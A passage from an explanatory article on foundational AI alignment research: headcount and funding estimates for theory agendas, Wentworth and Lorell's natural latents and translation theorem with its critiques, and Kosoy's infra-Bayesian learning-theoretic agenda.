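The fall in share is easier to defend. Even if all ten carried on, agent foundations would make up 2.9% of the field in 2025, compared with 3.4% in 2023. The share stays level only if one also cuts Dovetail's 2023 headcount to 2 and leaves every other organisation's unchanged. That combination is unlikely, since many of the others were smaller in 2023 too. McAleese probably also undercounts the large companies. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his figure of 30, and another was surprised at how low his figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were. Correcting any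 undercount would make agent foundations an even smaller part of the field today.

The decline is smaller under a wider definition of foundational research. McAleese classifies the Alignment Research Center (4 FTEs) as theoretical research, and Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2) as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Timaeus works on singular learning theory and Simplex on computational mechanics. With these three included, the total falls from 30 in 2023 to 22 in 2025. Without MIRI, it rises from 20 to 22.

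### Counting by line of research

The *Shallow reviews* are annual surveys of technical AI safety that began in 2023. They divide the field into agendas, lines of research that may involve several organisations or only one person. In 2025 the reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. Arb Research puts nine agendas under "Theory" and gives headcounts for eight of them.

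| Agenda | Aim | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Let an AI modify itself without losing its goals | 1 | 10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer an AI's goals whatever hardware or software it runs on | 1 | 10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that training becomes safe given enough data, time or capacity | 5 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict a network's rare behaviour from its workings | 1 | 10 |
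| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful agents will seek power or accept shutdown | 1 | 10 |
| Other corrigibility work | Find out what stops AI systems accepting correction | 1 | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and could translate between them | 1 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **73** |

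The review that covers the most theory has no headcount for agent foundations, the branch people usually ask about.

Six of the eight agendas have the same estimate, 1–10 FTEs, and they account for 54 of the 59 FTEs between the low and high totals. For those six, the reviewers indicated little more than that someone works on the subject and that the team is not big. If each has about three people, the eight agendas together have around 28. But that figure is a guess based on other guesses, and the errors may not cancel out because the same small group made all the estimates.

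Some people also appear more than once. Demski, the only person named under tiling agents, is also listed under agent foundations. Eisenstat is listed under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and John Wentworth and David Lorell are listed under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. Arb Research allows this deliberately because researchers work on several things, but it means that somebody may be counted twice even in the figure of 14.

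Theory is a small part of AI safety even at the top of this wide range. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 FTEs work on capability evaluations, which test what AI models can do, and more than 100 on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Either figure is larger than the high estimates for all eight theory agendas combined. Those estimates leave out some agent foundations researchers, but there would have to be more than 27 of them to make up the difference, and McAleese finds 8.

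The range can't show a trend. The number of theory researchers could fall by two-thirds in a year, from 60 to 20, and both figures would still lie between 14 and 73.

### Comparing one year with another

The same sum for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives about 35 to 196 FTEs for theory, compared with 14 to 73 for 2025. The total therefore appears to have fallen by around 60% in the year after MIRI's team left.

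Nearly all of this comes from a change in the headings. In 2024, "Theory" included three entries on cooperation among AI systems and people, which together had 21 to 110 FTEs. In 2025, Arb Research moved such work to a new top-level section called "Multi-agent first".

| What the total includes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything under "Theory" | 35–196 | 14–73 |
| "Theory" without cooperation | 14–86 | 14–73 |
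| "Theory" with cooperation and multi-agent work | 35–196 | 54–138 |

Without the cooperation entries, the low ends are about equal. The high end is lower in 2025, mainly because six entries are marked 1–10, down from eight, and dropping one takes ten FTEs off the high end however few people were involved. Some of the dropped work moved to another heading. Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo were listed in 2024 under a theory entry on how agents can be made up of smaller agents, and in 2025 they are under the multi-agent heading. The last row is not a fair comparison either, because the multi-agent section includes practical tools as well as theory.

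Arb Research files singular learning theory under "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", among methods for understanding the inside of models, and gives that entry 10 to 50 FTEs. Counting that entry as theory would raise the 2025 theory total to between 24 and 123, so a decision about what counts as foundational can affect the total more than a year of change in the field. This classification doesn't create a false trend, though, because the reviewers also kept this work outside theory in earlier years.

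It is safer to follow individual programmes. In the table below, question marks are the reviewers' own.

| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | No figure | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Altair's group (Dovetail) | No separate entry | 2 | Part of agent foundations, no figure |
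| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | 3? | 1–10 | Not under theory |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is an attempt by Tamsin Leake and others to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. It is the only programme in the table that drops out of the theory section without an obvious successor.

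Most of the other apparent changes come from rounding. The reviewers usually guessed a single number in 2023 and usually gave a range from 2024 on, so natural abstractions may have had two people working on it throughout. An entry can also keep its name while the people change. The behaviour alignment theory entry listed Marcus Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in 2023, but Cohen and four new people in 2024. Only the learning-theoretic agenda has precise figures for all three years, and it grew by one person.

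None of the surviving programmes clearly shrank. The clear loss was MIRI's agent foundations work, which the 2024 reviewers moved to a list they call the "Graveyard", though they noted that some of its people were still working on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025, so it does not include Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiment that launched in June 2026 with plans to hire.

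### Announced grants

For each agenda, the 2024 reviewers also recorded the funding that had been public in 2023 and 2024.

| Agenda or group | Announced funding, 2023–24 | FTEs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | $123,000 | 3 |
| Altair's group (Dovetail) | $60,000 | 2 |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | $55,000 | 1–10 |
| Timaeus | $700,050 | 10+? |
| Alignment Research Center, theory | $1.7 million | 1–10 |
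| Redwood Research, for comparison | $6.4 million | 9 |

The first three add up to $238,000, less than 4% of what Redwood Research received. Redwood works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The reviewers found no figure for natural abstractions.

These sums can't be all the money the theorists had. For the learning-theoretic agenda, $123,000 comes to $41,000 per researcher for two years, which is hardly enough to live on. Kosoy also had support from ARIA, a British government research funder, for work on AI with formal safety guarantees. The figures would also leave out small private grants and savings. They are therefore better evidence that funders made few large public commitments to this research than they are of its cost.

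They also leave out the largest change, MIRI's decision to stop, which doesn't appear as a cancelled grant because MIRI paid its researchers from its own funds. Ten salaried researchers would cost far more than $238,000 over two years. If McAleese's headcount for MIRI is roughly right, agent foundations lost more money when MIRI withdrew than those three programmes had publicly raised. The series has no totals for 2025 because Arb Research did not collect funding figures that year.

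### Output

The *Shallow reviews* had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research gives two reasons for the jump: "We looked harder and the field has grown." How much each contributed is unknown.

Four theory programmes have lists of their work in both of the last two editions: the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, behaviour alignment theory and heuristic explanations. Together they went from 16 listed items to 31. That is no sign of decline, but it is not a doubling of output either. A proposal by Wentworth and Lorell on the shutdown problem is in both years' lists, and the 2025 list for natural abstractions includes the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a 2024 paper by academic machine-learning researchers outside the programme.

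The lists also contain mistakes. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, complained in a comment that the 2025 review listed three of its works under titles that did not exist, although the links were correct, and a critique of its work that seemed not to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Arb Research used language models to sort and filter links, and says that people then checked the results.

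Foundational work is probably the hardest kind for such a review to find. The reviewers looked for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts on two forums. They admit they mostly find work that people can already write up as papers. A theorist who spends a year getting clearer about what an agent is may produce nothing the reviewers can link to. MIRI's private 2017 programme would barely have shown up either.

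The agent foundations list for 2025 has ten items. Cole Wyeth, who is not among the eight people named in the entry, wrote or co-wrote four of them. In a branch this small, one productive newcomer can offset several departures in a paper count, and losing one person could make the field look as if it had collapsed.

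## What is the natural abstractions programme, and what has it proved?

Natural abstractions is one of the programmes that stayed roughly the same size through 2024. John Wentworth began it around 2020, starting from the hypothesis that very different minds learning about the same world will settle on similar concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict it. The concept "tree" and the temperature of a gas are both examples.

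A box of gas illustrates why different minds might summarise the world in the same way. When molecules collide, any error in what an observer knows about their speeds grows. After a short time, almost everything the observer knew about individual molecules is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help, because collisions don't change them. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) argues that a person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas this way. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" work similarly, though they are messier.

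If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will contain recognisable versions of many human concepts, and researchers can look for them. Wentworth's plan is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and then direct the AI's internal search for plans towards it. If the hypothesis is false, an AI might predict the world accurately using concepts that people can't recognise. A researcher who found what looked like the concept of human wellbeing in such a system could not be sure what it referred to.

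Agent foundations also needs a theory of concepts. People care about things like their families and music, not the positions of particles, so a theory of what an agent wants has to explain what these higher-level things are.

### Natural latents

The programme's main mathematical idea is the natural latent. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly, such as a coin's bias (its long-run proportion of heads). In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) split the observations into parts, say $X_1$ and $X_2$, and call a latent $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions.

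- Mediation: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In symbols, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, so each condition has a version that allows a small error $\epsilon$, measured in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.) Approximate mediation means that the parts share at most $\epsilon$ bits of information once $\Lambda$ is known, or $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon$. Approximate redundancy means that seeing any one part leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, or $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for each $i$.

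Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. If the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500, each part estimates the bias with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.022$ for a roughly fair coin. The two estimates are therefore almost the same, and redundancy holds approximately. With only two flips, one in each part, mediation still holds but redundancy fails, because a single flip rules out almost nothing about the bias and the two flips may well differ.

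However, the bias is a real number, and no finite run of flips determines every digit of it, so applying the redundancy condition requires rounding. Coarser rounding makes redundancy easier to satisfy but weakens mediation, because the discarded digits still link the two halves.

Some systems have no natural latent. Take two fair coins that match 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so no informative quantity can be read with certainty from each coin alone. If the latent is a constant, it leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. If it is the first coin, someone who sees only the second still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be read from every part and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

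### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment and may explain it with quite different latents. It makes three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bb give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. They agree on how to divide the observations into those parts.
3. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

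Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. "A function of Bob's" means that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of Alice's.

The proof is short in the exact case. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation. Because Alice's latent is natural, $f_1(X_1)$ always equals $f_2(X_2)$, and this also holds under Bob's model because he gives the observations the same probabilities. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. So each value of Bob's latent determines a single value of Alice's.

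For the other direction, Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

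The result also holds approximately. If one latent satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and another satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the first determines the second with at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty remaining. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the majority could go either way. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

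How much this helps with alignment depends largely on the first assumption. Alice and Bob may disagree about some parts of the world, but the theorem covers only the parts where they make the same predictions. An AI much more capable than people would predict many things better than they do, and the theorem would not cover those things. But people kept their concept of water when they learned that it was H₂O, even though the discovery changed what they predicted about it. A reader who raised this example thought that a related version of natural latents, based on the lengths of computer programs, depended less on agreement.

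The theorem also doesn't show that any mind uses natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument for that. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so it would suit a system with little room to store or pass on information. It is also the largest summary that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing. This argument is plausible, but whether minds converge on concepts of this kind is still an empirical question. The theorem establishes what would follow for translation if they did.

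### Two conjectures settled in 2026

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of a natural latent. The deterministic definition is the one above. The stochastic definition has a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that someone who has seen either part would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists to within a comparable error. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, after working on it for most of four months, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it.

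In 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture. Language models wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has a great many cases, and Lorell hoped that a simpler one would show why the result is true. The programme needs that explanation as well as a correct proof, because it aims to understand abstraction.

Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher, also used language models and Lean, and refuted another of the pair's conjectures, that any set of observations has a largest approximately redundant summary, from which one can work out every other redundant summary. The exact version is true. If you draw a line between a value of $X_1$ and a value of $X_2$ whenever the two can occur together, the values fall into connected clusters. Either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone reveals the cluster, and the cluster determines anything else that each of them reveals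 on its own.

Wentworth and Lorell explain in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* that they wanted the approximate version partly because it would have made natural latents easier to compute. Wentworth valued the counterexample at $300 of a possible $500. The amount depended on how thoroughly the counterexample ruled out similar conjectures, so he presumably thinks some of them might still be true.

### Condensation and factored space models

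Two related theories come from researchers who worked on agent foundations at MIRI. Sam Eisenstat's theory, condensation, treats a set of concepts as a filing system. A person stores what they know about many observations in separate files and aims to read as little as possible to answer a question about any group of those observations.

Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unrelated strings of 10 random bits each. The observation $X_1$ consists of $A$ and $B$, and the observation $X_2$ consists of $A$ and $C$. The table shows how many bits one has to read to recover each observation.

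| Filing system | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one file | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One file for each observation | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Separate files for $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Only the last system lets you answer every question with as little effort as possible. Eisenstat's central result is that any two filing systems close to this ideal must divide up the information in roughly the same way. So he too derives agreement between minds, but by assuming that both organise what they know efficiently.

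In this example $A$ is also a natural latent. The theories differ when we add a third observation that is unrelated to $A$. Then $A$ is not a natural latent over all three, because the third observation does not reveal it, and we have to consider the first two separately to find it. Condensation handles every group of observations at once and gives each group a file for whatever its members share. That seems closer to how people's concepts work, since most concepts apply to some things and not others. Resolution's Agent Foundations team now uses condensation.

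*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2024) studies how descriptions at different levels of detail fit together. Researchers usually describe what depends on what with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Causal graphs work well when all the variables are at the same level of detail. They are awkward for the speeds of a gas's molecules and its temperature, because the speeds determine the temperature by definition rather than causing it in the ordinary sense.

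A factored space represents each possible state of the world as a combination of separate factors. Every variable, detailed or coarse, is a function of those factors. Two variables are structurally independent if no factor affects both. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every assignment of independent probabilities to the factors.

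For example, let the factors be two coin flips, and let a third variable record whether the flips match. If the second coin is fair, the first flip gives no information about whether they match. But if the second coin lands heads 70% of the time, the chance of a match is 70% after a head on the first coin and 30% after a tail. The first flip and the third variable both depend on the first coin, so they are not structurally independent.

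Factored space models let researchers state exactly how a proposed concept relates to the underlying details. Unlike natural latents and condensation, they do not predict which concepts a mind will form.

### Do AI models converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already visible. Small children learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that they have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear it. Engineers can also merge parts of separately trained neural networks and get a working network.

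The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which compared models trained on images with models trained on text. The larger the models were, the more they agreed about which items are similar. The paper suggests that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it names after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

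Later researchers have disagreed about how much of this is real. One common test finds each item's nearest neighbours in two models and counts how many the models share. Another, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected both scores for the agreement expected by chance. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA mostly disappeared. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall pattern of similarities.

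Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a possible flaw in this conclusion. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and keep the best match. They show that correcting this best score for chance can itself remove the growth in CKA. As of October 2026, there is good evidence that models converge on local neighbourhoods, but whether they also converge on the overall layout is an open question.

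*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with convergence. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. So a high score can reflect a shared architecture, and training made the models less alike by this measure. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

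This is good evidence against reading a raw CKA score as a measure of shared concepts, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. A single score can't show whether networks are similar because they learned the same things or because, as may happen with untrained networks, they all pass on the input in much the same scrambled form. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data, not to a common model of reality. But if many texts have the same statistics because they describe the same world, that similarity is close to what Wentworth would predict.

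*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported agreement may come from spurious correlations, whose number grows with the space of possible correlations. It recommends testing what models use their representations for. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including for convergence with the human brain, but finds no consensus about what the representations are converging to.

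Small models make it easier to see what networks learn, and the evidence from them is mixed on whether different networks learn the same features. Networks trained to recognise images often develop similar features. But in 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, and found that the networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

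These experiments measure whether two models arrange items similarly. Models could do that without having any concept that satisfies mediation and redundancy, so none of the experiments tests for natural latents. A direct test would identify a natural latent in the training data and then look for it inside several different networks.

### Objections and replies

Arb Research lists four critiques of the programme, by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, Nate Soares, Martin Soto and Alfred Harwood. The first two date from 2023, before natural latents were introduced, and later mathematical work has resolved one of their main complaints.

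Wentworth's early theorems concerned infinite collections or infinitely long chains of variables. Soares, who shared Wentworth's hopes for the subject, spent a long time trying to get a finite version from him but failed. Soares also found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. He complained that the theorem therefore didn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Chan and his co-authors Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave the example of a spinning gear, whose speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. A theory of what remains relevant at infinite distance would leave that speed out.

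Wentworth agreed he had underestimated the difficulty of the finite case. The translation theorem now covers two finite sets of observations, with explicit error bounds. Soares also thought Wentworth had oversold his results, and that complaint is a good reason to distinguish the theorem from the larger hypothesis.

Chan also objected that whether information is redundant depends on how one divides up the system, and this objection still applies. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, since either one reveals the side. But one can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two quantities may share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so the structure of the universe strongly favours dividing systems into neighbouring patches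 of space and time. That may be enough for gases and gears, but it did not persuade his critics that every reasonable description divides systems this way. The translation theorem does not resolve the problem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the parts.

Chan and his co-authors also pointed out that information can be present without being usable. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, but nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Wentworth accepted this point in 2023 and made it his main problem. The problem matters a great deal for the plan to read an AI's concepts, because researchers need a translation they can carry out.

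There may also be far too many natural latents. Adragna, a fellow at Dovetail, considers a collection of dogs. "Dog" is a natural latent over the whole collection, but any smaller group of dogs may also have something in common, and ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. Soares had similarly guessed that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which ones it notices. Supporters can reply that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and that minds should favour those. No one has yet proved that minds follow this ranking.

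Soto and Harwood go further and question whether the world determines concepts at all. Soto argued that pressure is a useful summary of a gas only for observers whose senses and goals concern large-scale properties. Wentworth replied that even someone who cares about one molecule's later position can't predict it any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow, because collisions destroy the other information. When Soto pressed him, he agreed that different senses could lead to different summaries.

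Wentworth's main defence is that capable agents overcome such limits. People can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras and now have the concept. Soto worried that an AI might come to care about some strange pattern of molecules and reshape its concepts around that pattern. Wentworth thought people could learn the new concept once they paid attention to it, just as the AI could learn human concepts.

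Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds share concepts, it is because the minds themselves are alike. He imagines two programs that play a game by turning pixels black or white on a six-by-six grid. The programs are identical except for their goals. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white border and a black centre. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre". Harwood thinks that repeatedly adding conditions to rule out such cases eventually reduces the hypothesis to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

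In reply, Wentworth rejected most of those conditions. He wrote that agents need to share an environment, but they don't need similar senses, constraints or goals. A failure of capable agents with different goals to converge would be evidence against the hypothesis. He also expects natural concepts to form a discrete set. For instance, agents might track a gear's speed or its temperature, but they wouldn't each use a different mixture of the two. An agent could do without such concepts, but it would need enormously more computation or data.

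This is a real prediction, but it applies only to agents with fairly general abilities. The programs in Harwood's game have none, so the game is a poor counterexample. The restriction also lets Wentworth dismiss any failed test by saying that the agents were not general enough. To prevent this, someone would have to specify, before running the experiment, how general an agent must be.

The concepts that matter most for alignment may be the least natural. One critic of Wentworth's plan accepted that natural abstractions exist but thought that "love", "humour" and perhaps "consciousness" depend on how human minds are built. If so, an AI could share people's concept of a tree but lack the concepts it would need to want what they want. Wentworth's examples come mostly from physics, so they do little to answer this objection.

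### Where the programme stands

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a "major foothold" and says he and Lorell are now looking for the next one. He divides the remaining work into two approaches. Researchers can start from physical systems and work out which summaries suit them, or start from trained networks and work out how they come to represent patterns in the data.

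The physical approach has produced most of the results. It began with what Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, according to which, roughly, information that travels a long way must be almost perfectly conserved along the route. Work on natural latents added the requirement that such information be available in many places. Natural latents can also help break a large summary into components, for example by describing a circuit as separate wires and transistors. They identify which information matters, but not how to represent it. They might identify which variables belong in a law about gases or circuits, but not the law itself. There is also no good method for filling in realistic small-scale detail from a large-scale summary.

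Wentworth says the approach through networks is "much more wide open". He has some mathematical tools for it but no answer to the central question of how the structure of the environment ends up in a network. Reading an AI's concepts would depend most directly on this part of the work, so the programme is still far from its practical goal.

A commenter who had followed the work until mid-2024 doubted that natural latents were much progress even as a theory of human concepts. They thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and that he had conflated things as different as a particular object and a category such as "tree". They recommended studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly. The translation theorem is correct even if this criticism is fair, but it may then cover fewer human concepts.

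Chan and his co-authors complained in 2023 that the programme had run no major experiments, although Wentworth originally developed the theory to test the hypothesis. In 2026 Wentworth spent several months mainly on interpretability experiments, with Anthropic's Claude writing the code. He found Claude's interpretations of the results and its suggestions for what to try next mostly useless.

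## What is the learning-theoretic agenda trying to prove?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents in which "this AI is aligned with this person" is a precise statement and people could prove that a training procedure makes it true. Kosoy starts from the learner, whereas Wentworth starts from the structure of the world and asks which concepts suit it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls her strategy "desiderata-first". She asks what a safe agent would have to satisfy before she looks for an algorithm, while many other researchers start from an algorithm that might grow into general AI.

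In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy compares the proofs she wants to those in cryptography. A security proof replaces a series of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake, with a list of assumptions that people can check, though it doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also argues that experiments alone can't show how an AI will behave at a new scale or in a new setting.

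Kosoy thinks that any fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. If an AI lacks some ability that researchers don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the ability, its makers haven't accounted for something important, and they will probably fail to align it because alignment is a small target. This argument seems too strong. Engineers often build reliable things without understanding every aspect of them, and some gaps in understanding matter much more than others.

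Kosoy starts from AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable world, and much of her programme lists its flaws. The best-known part of the programme is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel to deal with non-realizability, where a learner's hypotheses leave out the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and plans for the worst distribution in the set.

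### A rule that covers half of the data

A learner can't avoid non-realizability by considering every possible environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that "no free lunch" theorems imply that no agent can treat all environments as equally likely, or even as possible.

Suppose that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0. The odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the learner can represent, though nine out of ten are 1. A Bayesian learner starts with equal probability on two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, even-numbered bits are always 0 and each odd-numbered bit has a 90% chance of being 0. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin flip.

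| Next odd bit, next even bit | Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Multiply by 0.4 |
| 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Multiply by 3.6 |

Twenty bits contain nine pairs of the first type and one of the second, which multiply the odds by $0.4^9 \times 3.6 \approx 0.0009$. The learner now gives A a probability of less than 0.1%, so it assigns about equal probability to 0 and 1 for the next even bit. Its confidence in the rule never recovers, even though the rule has never failed and A includes it, because A's wrong predictions about the odd bits lower the probability of the whole hypothesis.

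Adding a third hypothesis that combines the rule with fair coin flips for the odd bits would fix this case. But when the true hypothesis is missing, nothing in general prevents another from winning because it predicts the odd bits well, even though it predicts the even bits badly.

AIXI's enormous set of hypotheses does help here. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a learner with such a set comes to predict the even bits correctly, even if no computer could generate the odd ones. David Matolcsi, who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy, discusses their theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. When he wrote it in 2023, nobody knew whether the same was true if the even bits were only 0 most of the time. The theorem is also of little use to anyone who wants guarantees about a real learner, because no computer can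 run this one.

An infra-Bayesian learner can use a hypothesis that covers only the even bits, such as the set $\Psi$ of all probability distributions under which every even bit is 0. In one member of $\Psi$ the odd bits are coin flips, and in another they spell out *Hamlet* in binary. No odd bit can count against $\Psi$, because for every sequence of odd bits some member of $\Psi$ produces it. A set can also express a noisy rule, for example by including every distribution that gives each even bit at least a 90% chance of being 0. Economists call the uncertainty about the odd bits Knightian, meaning the learner has no basis for assigning them probabilities.

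### Planning for the worst

A set of distributions doesn't give an action a single expected value. The infra-Bayesian rule is to choose the policy $\pi$ with the best worst-case expected utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

Suppose the agent can bet on each bit before seeing it, or abstain. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong bet loses $2. A bet that an even-numbered bit will be 0 wins under every distribution in $\Psi$, but any bet on an odd-numbered bit loses under some distribution. The agent therefore bets only on even-numbered bits and is sure to win $1 every two bits. The Bayesian learner must be at least two-thirds confident to bet, so it soon stops betting and wins nothing more.

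An agent that assumed the worst about everything would be useless. But an infra-Bayesian agent may have many hypotheses, each a set, and give them ordinary prior probabilities $w_i$. It maximises the weighted average of the worst cases, $\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in \Psi_i} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the agent's chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. If the evidence favours that hypothesis, the agent can plan for next week. Defenders of the theory therefore say the agent assumes the worst only about what it has no way to know.

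Learning from evidence takes more care than it does for a Bayesian. The distribution that is worst for an entire plan may not be worst for the part that remains after an observation. So an agent that simply updated each distribution in its set might abandon a plan it had rightly judged best. To prevent this, the infra-Bayesian update attaches a number $b$ to each distribution, which records the value the plan would have had in the branches that did not happen. If $g$ is the agent's payoff and $L$ is 1 in the branches that fit the observation and 0 elsewhere, the update before rescaling is

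$$(\mu,\, b) \mapsto \big(\mu L,\ \ b + \mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

If every set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### What a regret bound promises

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earns and what the best policy for its environment would have earned. That standard is too high for a learner that can't represent its environment. Infra-Bayesian regret instead compares the learner with the best *guarantee* available to someone who knew which hypothesis was true. If $V_\Psi$ is the highest average reward per round that any policy can guarantee under $\Psi$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

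$$\text{Reg}(\pi, \Psi, T) = \max_{\theta}\ \Big( T \cdot V_\Psi - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\theta$ ranges over all environments consistent with $\Psi$, including hostile ones that react to what the learner does.

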